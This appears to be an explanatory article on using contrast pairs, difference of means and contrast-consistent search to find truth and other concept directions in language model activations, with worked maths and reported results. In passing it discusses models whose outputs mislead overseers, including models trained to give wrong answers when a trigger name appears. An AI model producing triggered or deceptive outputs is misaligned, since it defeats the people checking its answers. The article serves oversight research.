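# Do contrast pairs recover concept directions in language model activations?

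## Contrast pairs and what it means to recover a concept direction

A contrast pair is two prompts that differ, ideally, in a single property, such as whether the answer they contain is true. Researchers feed both prompts to a language model, compare its internal states, and look for a direction in those states that represents the property. Such a direction would let them read the property without trusting the model's written answers, or change it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a small classifier, without labels, to give confident and opposite answers to the two halves of each pair. Truth is the main test case, but researchers look for sentiment, character traits and other concepts in similar ways. They still dispute whether the resulting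 directions track the intended concept or some other difference between the prompts.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token, and the next layer works from those activations. Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers, and each of its activations holds 2,304 numbers. We write φ(x) for the activation that prompt x produces at the layer and token the experimenter chooses. For Gemma 2-2B, φ(x) is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Burns and colleagues usually took the last token in the last layer, although the middle layers gave better results for two of their six models.

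A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property off activations. It multiplies every number in φ(x) by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + c)

Here θ is the list of weights, c is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since θ has one entry for each entry of φ(x), it is a direction in the same space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. The probe is deliberately linear so that it can do little more than detect what the model has already computed. A powerful classifier might compute the answer itself.

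The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions. An early piece of evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to single words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. For example, transformers, the usual architecture of language models, represent the days of the week in a circle. How researchers describe the concept also matters. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A failed search for a direction may therefore mean only that the experimenter's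 description of the concept doesn't match how the model represents it.

### What differs within a pair

Burns and colleagues turn each yes-no question into a contrast pair by answering it both ways. For example, x+ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x- is "Are cats mammals? No".

The most obvious difference is the last word. The halves also differ in truth, since cats are mammals and only "Yes" is right. Burns and colleagues name both differences and want to recover the second. If the prompt first says that Alice thinks cats are not mammals, the halves also differ in whether they agree with an earlier statement, since only "No" agrees with Alice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, built prompts of this type to see which difference the methods would pick up. Other differences are unintended. One half is usually the more probable text,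 whether or not it is true. In COPA, a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects, the two candidate answers often differ in sentiment, as Schouten and Bloem (2025) noticed in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*.

"Yes" is always in x+, so its contribution to φ(x+) − φ(x-) is nearly the same for every question, and subtracting the average activation from each side (mean-centring) largely removes it. The true answer is in x+ for some questions and in x- for others, such as "Is 22+59=237?", also from Burns and colleagues. The answer that agrees with Alice also varies with her opinion, so mean-centring leaves both truth and agreement in place. If Alice is right every time, truth and agreement coincide on every pair, and no analysis of those pairs can distinguish them.

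Labels would help to pick out the right difference, but Burns and colleagues argue for doing without them because the people who write them are liable to make the same mistakes as the model. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody has a ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what people think they know, so a probe trained on human labels might learn to predict human opinion.

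This case against labels is not conclusive. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually still recover the correct answer from the model's activations, even when its output was wrong. So a probe trained on trustworthy labels may still work to some extent when the model's outputs are unreliable. Unsupervised methods are for cases where such labels don't exist, but they need another way to identify which difference within a contrast pair is the intended one.

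### Separating and translating directions

"The direction of a concept" can mean two things, which Schouten and Bloem distinguish. The separating direction, n, is the one a classifier needs. It stands at right angles to the boundary between activations with one value of the concept and activations with the other, so that the two halves of every pair fall on opposite sides:

sign(n · φ(x+)) = −sign(n · φ(x-))

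The translating direction, t, is the one along which an activation has to move for the concept to take its other value. In the ideal case every pair satisfies

φ(x+) = φ(x-) + α t

for some number α, which may differ in size and sign from pair to pair. To read a concept one wants n, and to change it one wants t.

The directions n and t need not coincide, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let each activation be a(1, 0) + b(1, 1), where a = ±1 is the concept and b = ±1 is another feature, such as the topic of the question, that both halves of a pair share. The table lists the four possible activations with their scores (dot products) along two directions.

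| a | b | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |

Within a pair, b stays fixed and a flips, so the difference is always (2, 0) or (−2, 0) and the translating direction is (1, 0). This direction classifies a poorly, because two of the four points score zero but have opposite values of a. The direction (1, −1), at 45 degrees to it, scores every point at exactly a, because it is perpendicular to (1, 1) and so ignores b.

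For steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, (2, 0) is instead the better direction. Adding it turns a = −1 into a = +1 and leaves b unchanged. Adding (1, −1) makes the same change to a, but it also lowers b by one, because (1, −1) equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1). If b is the topic of the question, adding (1, −1) changes the topic along with the concept.

If the second feature is at right angles to the first, n and t are the same and the problem disappears. But a model that represents thousands of features in a few thousand dimensions can't keep them all at right angles. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem with two recording channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best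 classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, which gives the weights (1, −1) by the same arithmetic as in the table. The second channel gets as large a weight as the first even though it contains no brain signal, so the weights don't show where the signal is.

Any direction (1, −k) with k between 0 and 2 also separates the four points, but (1, −1) leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe with labels, tends towards this widest-gap direction on separable data, and so tilts away from the concept's direction. In real models, separating directions can differ widely. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, built two directions that were about 83 degrees apart, though each separated questions about real entities from questions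 about invented ones almost perfectly.

### Difference of means

A simple estimate of the translating direction is the difference of means. Take a set A of prompts with one value of the concept and a set B with the other, average the activations in each set, and subtract:

δ = (1/|A|) Σ φ(x) over x in A − (1/|B|) Σ φ(x) over x in B

In the worked example the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ = (2, 0), which points along t. This depends on b being balanced. If b matched a in three quarters of the examples, δ would be (3, 1), about 18 degrees from t. Contrast pairs guard against this error because both halves of a pair share the same b, so each value of b appears equally often on both sides. Other features that differ within a pair can still shift δ away from t.

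The experimenter also has to decide which activations go in set A and which go in set B. Subtracting the average of all the "No" halves from the average of all the "Yes" halves gives a direction for the word "Yes", which mean-centring removes. To get a direction for truth, the experimenter has to sort the halves by whether they are true, which requires labels. Sorting is easier for a character trait if one prompt asks for the trait and the other for its opposite, because the experimenter wrote the prompts and knows which is which.

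Marks and Tegmark also use δ as a probe, with p(x) = σ(δ · φ(x)) on centred activations. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies the same method to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For new data of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct δ for the variation in activations within each class, which tilts it towards n.

A blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives a theoretical argument for using δ as a steering direction. Suppose the model relies on an unknown linear readout of the concept, and assume only that this readout predicts the labels better than a constant guess. Then the readout must have a positive dot product with δ, so a push along δ moves it the right way. No other direction guarantees this for every such readout. The result holds even if the labels are noisy or the model's concept only resembles the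 human one. It does not establish how large the effect will be or what else the push will disturb.

### How to test a direction

The usual test is accuracy, the share of questions that the probe answers correctly, and it needs two reference points. One is the supervised ceiling, the accuracy of a probe trained with correct labels on the same activations. Burns and colleagues report an average accuracy over five models of 71.2% for CCS and 83.7% for this ceiling. If the ceiling is near chance, an unsupervised method's failure on those activations is weak evidence against the method. The ceiling is only approximate, because a probe trained on limited data may not find the best direction.

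The random-probe baseline is the accuracy of a probe whose direction is drawn at random. It is above 50% because CCS does not determine which side of the probe means "true", and Burns and colleagues score both readings and keep the better one. Guessing by coin flip scores about 52% this way on a test set of 400 questions, the typical size in their experiments. A random direction can score higher still if the true and false halves already lie far apart, in which case the accuracy comes from the pairs and not from the training. You cannot tell from accuracy which feature the probe uses, because a probe for truth and a probe for Alice's opinion score the same when truth and her opinion always agree.

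AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. AUROC is useful for comparing directions because it doesn't require a cut-off between "true" and "false", but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a cut-off chosen on one dataset will work on another. In the worked example, the direction (1, −1) has an AUROC of 1 and (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.875.

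*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found a similar gap in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Sadeghi and Becker computed a series of directions (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where Σ describes how activations vary within each class and I is the identity matrix. The larger λ is, the less that variation affects the direction. In the worked example, the formula gives (1 + λ, −1), which is close to the direction of n when λ is near zero and close to that of t when λ is very large. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe in the series reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means.

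Testing transfer to new data does more to identify the feature, provided the concept no longer correlates with its rivals in that data. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text with no factual content, where the only contrast was between likely and unlikely last words. These probes were accurate on simple statements about the meaning of Spanish words, where true sentences also tend to be probable. They did worse than chance on datasets where true sentences tend to be improbable, as happens with many negated statements. A probe for truth should be accurate on both kinds of dataset. But good transfer rules out only the rivals that the new data separate from truth, and Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

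Steering tests whether the model uses the direction when it produces its output. Lee and colleagues argue that this should be kept separate from whether a probe can decode the concept, and the evidence supports them. Marks and Tegmark tried to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true, and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts them as confidently as true statements. When the directions were computed from statements about cities and their negations, the difference of means scored 0.85, logistic regression 0.33 and CCS 0.31, although all three were about equally accurate as probes. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at an equal side effect, measured by how much the model's predictions changed on unrelated text. For truthfulness, their best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as much as the difference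 of means did, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

Successful steering is still weak evidence about which concept a direction represents. The direction that Marks and Tegmark took from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 in the same experiment, although it classified truth poorly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that spurious biases account for much of the effect of steering on individual inputs, and that steering some concepts has the opposite of the intended effect.

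Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering can have no effect even when a concept is present in the activations, because the direction at that layer does not align with the words the model would have to produce. Galeone and colleagues got a worse result with Gemma 2-2B. Their difference of means perfectly separated real from invented entities, but adding it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. The experiment detects whether an entity is unfamiliar but tries to control whether the model declines to answer, so at least part of the gap between detection and steering may arise because these are two different concepts, not because one concept has two directions.

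## How contrast-consistent search works

CCS relies on a logical constraint instead of labels. If "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true, then "Are cats mammals? No" is false, and the same goes for any clear-cut yes-no question. Burns and colleagues therefore look for a direction in the activations that gives the two halves of every pair opposite values. The method needs only a list of yes-no questions and access to the activations, and it does not change the model's weights. The result is a linear probe that can also answer new questions.

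### From a question to two probabilities

The first step is to write out each question with both answers, which gives x+ and x-. The answers can be words other than "Yes" and "No". For a film review, the prompt asks whether the sentiment is positive or negative, and one version ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". Burns and colleagues used about nine wordings per dataset to make the results depend less on any one phrasing.

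The model processes both halves, and the experimenter records φ(x+) and φ(x-). Mean-centring comes next:

φ̃(x+) = φ(x+) − μ+

φ̃(x-) = φ(x-) − μ-

Here μ+ is the average activation over all the x+ prompts and μ- is the average over all the x- prompts, with separate averages for each wording. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but they don't consider this essential.

Without mean-centring, a probe could satisfy the CCS objective by outputting 1 for every "Yes" half and 0 for every "No" half. The two halves of each pair would get opposite outputs, but the predicted answer to every question would be "Yes". Centring prevents this because the centred "Yes" halves average zero along every direction, so they can't all lie on the same side of zero.

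Centring works best when the two answers are right equally often. Suppose true halves lie at +1 and false halves at −1 along the truth direction. If "Yes" is right half the time, the "Yes" halves average 0 and centring changes nothing along that direction. If "Yes" is right 90% of the time, they average 0.8, and centring moves the true ones to 0.2 and the false ones to −1.8. A little noise can then push the true ones across the boundary. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all their datasets, so their results don't show how much imbalance matters in practice.

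The probe then turns each centred activation into a probability that the statement is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + c)

We write p+ for p(x+) and p- for p(x-).

### The loss

Training adjusts θ and c to minimise a loss, a number that is small when the probabilities have the desired form. The CCS loss has two terms for each pair:

L_consistency = [p+ − (1 − p-)]²

L_confidence = [min(p+, p-)]²

The total is the average of their sum over all n pairs:

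L_CCS = (1/n) Σ (L_consistency + L_confidence)

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of them is 0. After training, p+ and 1 − p- are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", and they may differ slightly, so the method averages them:

p̃(q) = ½ [p+ + (1 − p-)]

It answers "Yes" if p̃(q) is above 0.5. The table works through the formulas for five possible outputs.

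| p+ | p- | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss | p̃(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The third row shows why the confidence term is needed. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything is perfectly consistent but doesn't help answer any question. The last row shows why the confidence term isn't enough on its own, since a probe that calls every statement false satisfies it completely.

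Without using labels, Burns and colleagues train θ ten times, each time from a random starting point and for 1,000 passes over the data, and keep the run with the lowest loss.

In practice, the confidence term matters more than the consistency term. Schouten and Bloem removed each in turn on five datasets where the full loss gives 87–100% accuracy with Meta's Llama-2-7b. Accuracy was still 81–100% with only the confidence term, but fell to 60–70% with only the consistency term. They then changed the training to rule out the solution in which every output is 0.5, but the consistency term alone still gave only 58–77%, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that solution.

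### Which side is "true"

The first two rows of the table have the same loss and opposite answers, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but cannot determine which group is true.

The symmetry is only approximate. Reversing a probe replaces every probability p with 1 − p, so the pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the loss drops from 0.05 to 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the original confidence term, which they say favors low probabilities without justification. Their corrected term is [min(p+, p-, 1 − p+, 1 − p-)]², which gives a total loss of 0.02 for both pairs. The original term's bias does not help find the sign, because it favors probabilities that sum to less than 1 whichever statement is true.

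Burns and colleagues keep whichever sign of the probe scores better on the test labels. Roger (2023) points out in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that this takes one bit of information from the labels. That is very little, but someone without labels would not know whether a probe was right 80% of the time or 20%. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) still picked the better sign when they used CCS as a baseline in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*.

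Burns and colleagues also propose a way to find the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22+59=237" in different groups. Then exactly one of them is true, so "cats are mammals and 22+59=237" must be false, and whichever group the probe puts it in is the false one. Joining the statements with "or" instead gives a true statement, which identifies the true group. This works only if the model processes the compound statement correctly.

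The original paper describes this only in principle. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. A blog post, *CCS on compound sentences*, gives some idea of how reliable the approach might be. It used two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes trained on single answers were about 75% accurate on conjunctions in both models, compared with 57–58% for random probes. On "or" statements they were only 61–64% accurate, compared with 55–56% for random probes.

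The sign is a single choice that can be made by majority over many conjunctions, so 75% accuracy may well be enough. But only conjunctions with one true part and one false part count toward the majority, and the blog post doesn't report accuracy separately for these.

### The argument that the direction is truth

Nothing in the formulas mentions truth. The case that CCS finds it rests on an argument with three premises:

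1. The model works out whether its input is true and represents the result along a direction in its activations.
2. Truth is consistent under negation: if the probability of "Yes" is p, the probability of "No" is 1 − p.
3. Few other features in a language model are consistent in this way.

So a direction that gives confident and opposite values to the two halves of many pairs probably represents truth.

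Burns and colleagues support the first premise by arguing that truth is useful for many tasks, so models should learn to represent it during training. They concede that a model must be able to judge whether a statement is true and must do so while reading it, and that it is unclear when both conditions hold. High accuracy from a probe trained with labels is evidence that the activations contain the information, but not that the model computes it as truth.

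The second premise is safe for questions with a definite answer. The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least support. Burns and colleagues find it plausible, but they do not survey a model's other features or check how many are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly.

The argument also assumes that CCS finds a consistent direction. Roger checked this on questions that the probe had not seen in training. The loss on these questions was sometimes higher than 0.2, which is the lowest loss a probe can get by giving the same output every time (fourth row of the table). The probe often gave both halves of a pair a high probability, or both a low one. Its answers were still mostly right, because the average p̃ can fall on the correct side even when one of the two probabilities is badly wrong.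 So the accuracy of CCS does not establish that its probe meets the consistency condition that motivated the method.

### The original results

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, story endings, common sense and whether one text implies another. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from COPA, the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest.

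The main comparison was with zero-shot prompting, which gives the model the question and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues calibrated this baseline by moving the cut-off until half of the predictions fell on each side. Calibration raised the baseline's average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

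| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beats the baseline by 4 points on average, but by less than 2 points without T5, and it does worse than the baseline on RoBERTa. CCS is also less sensitive to prompt wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts is 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

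Burns and colleagues mainly wanted a method that still works when the model's output is wrong, rather than a modest gain in accuracy. So they tried to mislead the models by putting a list of absurd answers before each question, for instance that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then give wrong answers. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

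This result is weaker than it looks because the prefix clearly disrupted only UnifiedQA. For the other five models, zero-shot accuracy fell by less than 3 points or rose. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and suggest that the prefix may lower accuracy simply because it is unlike the model's usual input.

There is some evidence that UnifiedQA imitated the absurd answers in the prefix. On film reviews, the prefix made the model give more probability to irrelevant words, including numbers like those in the answers. But copying numbers is not the same as asserting falsehoods, so the experiment shows only that CCS can stay accurate when the model's output is disturbed, not when the output is false. Even this result held only for activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which writes the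 answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as for zero-shot prompting.

A second experiment is better evidence that CCS doesn't simply recover the model's output. DeBERTa was trained to fill in blanks, so its output means little when the text has none. Burns and colleagues gave it Amazon reviews with no blanks and put the label in the middle of the prompt instead of at the end. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, while their best method based on the output reached 71.6%.

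They then trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the others to check whether it learns something specific to each dataset. Some of the other datasets used different answer words, such as "Positive" and "Negative" instead of "Yes" and "No". The probes transferred well in most cases. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Roger likewise found that a single probe trained on many datasets does about as well as a separate probe for each.

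CCS therefore seems to find something these tasks share, but the evidence is incomplete because Burns and colleagues choose the better sign for each test set. A probe that put true statements on one side for film reviews and on the other for general questions would still score well.

With a single wording per dataset, CCS often did well after training on very few contrast pairs, sometimes just one, although results varied widely between datasets. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that truth is prominent in the activations. The test relied partly on labels, because they chose the wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each dataset.

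### Weaker results on autoregressive models

Most current chatbots are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. GPT-J was the only autoregressive model in the original experiments, and CCS did poorly on it. The supervised ceiling for GPT-J was 78%, and CCS recovered about 40% of the margin between 50% and that ceiling, compared with about 80% for UnifiedQA. So GPT-J's activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

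The choice of layer may be part of the problem. When Roger added a few words after the answer, such as a confirmation that it was right, CCS became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, but logistic regression trained with labels did not. The extra words reduced CCS's accuracy less eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer keeps mainly what the model needs to predict the next token. The answer's truth may affect that prediction when the answer comes last, but a distracting phrase changes what the model has to predict. Bashkansky and colleagues also studied why CCS does poorly on autoregressive models, and report improving its performance.

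Results on newer models depend heavily on the questions. With activations from the middle of Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem got 99–100% accuracy on simple statements about numbers, cities and Spanish words, but 59% on COPA and 54% on RTE, which tests whether one text implies another. On some datasets, the results also depended heavily on the probe's random starting point. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports the same for Gemma 3, a newer Google model, where only 70 of 100 CCS runs reached 90% accuracy on held-out factual questions.

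Wen and colleagues tried CCS on harder tasks with Llama 3 models. CCS scored 67% at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% at judging which of two chatbot replies was better, even though they reported results for the best layer and the better sign. Their own label-free method, which Burns co-authored, scored 77%, 91% and 68%. It searches for a set of answers that are logically compatible and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them, rather than looking for a direction. The large gap on TruthfulQA suggests that CCS failed to extract knowledge the model had.

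### From yes-no questions to rankings

*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to concepts that come in degrees. The method looks for a direction along which a model orders items, such as countries by size or product reviews by how favourable they are.

The simplest version asks "Is A larger than B?" for every pair of items and applies the CCS loss unchanged. This takes many prompts, and it forces every comparison towards 0 or 1 even when two items are close. So Stoehr and colleagues also give each item its own prompt, let the probe assign it a score s between 0 and 1, and compare the scores in the loss:

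L = min[ max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m) ]

The margin m is 0.2. If the scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the second term is zero and so is the loss. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.2. The loss is zero whenever the two scores differ by at least 0.2, regardless of which is higher. The task is hard because a single direction has to separate all the pairs. A variant that compares three items at a time worked best, and another considers the whole list at once.

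Stoehr and colleagues tested these probes on six datasets. The probes ranked items better than prompting with small versions of DeBERTa and GPT-2, and at least as well with MPT-7B, a much larger model. The sign is still undetermined, and the evaluation counts a ranking and its reverse as the same. Stoehr and colleagues consider the undetermined sign less of a problem for rankings than for truth, because the order of the items is informative even if nobody knows which end is the top.

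## Whether consistency or salience does the work

CCS combines contrast pairs, mean-centring and a loss, and only the loss encodes logical consistency. If the loss explains CCS's accuracy, replacing it with a generic method should greatly reduce that accuracy. If accuracy hardly changes, the probe may be finding whatever differs most within the pairs. High accuracy would then mean that truth is salient in those activations, with much of the variance lying along its direction, rather than that consistency identified it.

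### Clustering the differences

A replacement is easy to build because the answers from CCS depend only on the difference between the two halves of a pair. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, show this in a few lines. CCS answers "Yes" when p̃(q) is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p+ is greater than p-. Both probabilities use the same constant c, and σ is an increasing function, so the condition reduces to

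θ · [φ̃(x+) − φ̃(x-)] > 0

The constant affects training but cancels out when the answer is computed. The probe can answer correctly even if true and false statements don't lie on opposite sides of a boundary, as long as the difference within each pair points the right way. Fry and colleagues give an example with a small T5 model in which the probe's 0.5 boundary doesn't cleanly separate true statements from false ones.

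Contrastive representation clustering (CRC), which Burns and colleagues introduced alongside CCS, sorts these differences into two groups directly. Ideally, one group contains the questions whose answer is "Yes" and the other those whose answer is "No". As with CCS, determining which group is which requires other information.

The simpler version, CRC-TPC, uses the top principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. It sorts questions into two groups by whether their differences have positive or negative scores along this direction.

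Variance has a weakness as a criterion, because it depends on scale. A model could double its activations along one direction and compensate in the next layer. Its behaviour would stay the same, but the variance along that direction would quadruple. The second version, bimodal salience search (CRC-BSS), therefore looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups. If d is the score of a difference along θ, the search minimises

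L(θ) = [var(d where d < 0) + var(d where d ≥ 0)] / var(d)

Scores of −3, −1, 1 and 3 give a loss of (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4. Scores of −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 give a loss of about 0.005, because the scores within each group are much closer together. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes neither loss.

Burns and colleagues compared both versions with CCS on the same models and datasets. The means again leave out T0.

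| Model | CCS | CRC-TPC | CRC-BSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| DeBERTa | 78.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| GPT-J | 61.7% | 60.8% | 61.9% |
| T5 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 67.4% |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| T0 | 77.6% | 65.3% | 79.0% |
| Mean without T0 | 71.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% |

CCS leads by about one point, mostly because of T5 and UnifiedQA. For comparison, Burns and colleagues estimate that the standard error of averages like these is at most about 0.8 points. Resisting the misleading prefix doesn't require the CCS loss either. With the prefix, the accuracy of CRC-BSS on UnifiedQA rose from 80.0% to 83.4%, almost matching the 83.8% for CCS. The accuracy of CRC-TPC fell by only 2 points, compared with 9.5 for zero-shot prompting.

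Burns and colleagues read these results as a sign that truth is salient, which might explain why CCS needs so little data. Emmons (2023), whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, was more critical, arguing that if the top principal component is roughly 98% as accurate as CCS, then the contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's accuracy, and the consistency loss may not be very important. The 98% figure slightly overstates how close the two methods are, because random guessing would already be 50% accurate. CRC-TPC's improvement over chance is about 95% of CCS's, which still supports Emmons.

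Random directions provide further support. Fry and colleagues tested several methods on five datasets, using activations from UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. Average accuracy was 63.9% for random probes, 71.1% for CCS, 73.1% for the top principal component and 86.7% for supervised probes. Random probes, which require no training, therefore achieved about two thirds of CCS's margin over 50%.

Farquhar and colleagues checked whether CCS and the top principal component also give the same answers to individual questions. Two methods that are each 80% accurate, with independent errors, would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case they examined, CCS and the top principal component agreed more often than independent errors would predict. They take this as evidence that the consistency condition has little effect on what CCS finds. This evidence is fairly weak, because any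 two probes on the same activations are likely to fail on the same hard questions. They also found that in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the top principal component was generally at least as accurate as CCS, and its results varied less between runs.

### Why maximising variance also rewards consistency

The similar results are less surprising once we write out what a principal component maximises. Let X = θ · φ̃(x+) and Y = θ · φ̃(x-) be the scores of the two halves along a direction θ of length 1. The variance of their difference is

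Var(X − Y) = E[(X − Y)²] − (E[X] − E[Y])²

where E is the average over all pairs. Mean-centring makes E[X] and E[Y] zero, so the last term vanishes. Expanding the square leaves

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms correspond to confidence, because they are large when the scores lie far from zero. The last term corresponds to consistency, because it is positive when the scores of a pair's two halves tend to have opposite signs. A method that maximises this variance therefore rewards both properties, even though it wasn't designed to.

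The table shows how the two parts trade off. In the first three rows, X and Y take the values 1 and −1 equally often. In the last row they take the values 3 and −3.

| Scores of the two halves | Confidence: E[X²] + E[Y²] | Consistency: −2E[XY] | Variance of X − Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Always equal | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unrelated, three times as large | 18 | 0 | 18 |

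The second row is a feature that both halves share, such as the topic of the question. It cancels out, so it doesn't affect the top principal component. The method would choose the last direction over the first, even though the first is perfectly consistent and the last is not consistent at all. Consistency increases the variance along a direction, but a large enough difference in scale can outweigh that effect.

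Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this identity. In a blog post on a successor to CCS, EleutherAI uses it to argue that CRC-TPC is better motivated than it first appears, since a logically consistent speaker who asserts a statement should not also assert its negation. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) use it to explain why unsupervised probes can find features other than truth. Any feature with large, opposite values in the two halves of a contrast pair gets a low CCS loss and a high variance. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues use cluster normalisation to try to remove such features when they are unrelated to truth, before training the probe.

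Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report evidence that salience matters more in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, the top principal component and several other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. One of their datasets, LIAR, consists of political statements labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, and the prompt specified which to classify. Most methods did well when the prompt asked for political leaning and badly when it asked for accuracy, so they found the more salient property regardless of the prompt.

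### What the two terms of the loss do

Schouten and Bloem found that removing the confidence term lowers accuracy more than removing the consistency term. The table gives their average accuracies over 30 random starting points, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b.

| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, trivial solution excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
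| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% | 59% |
| Spanish words | 99% | 96% | 64% | 74% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% | 67% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% | 64% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% | 58% |

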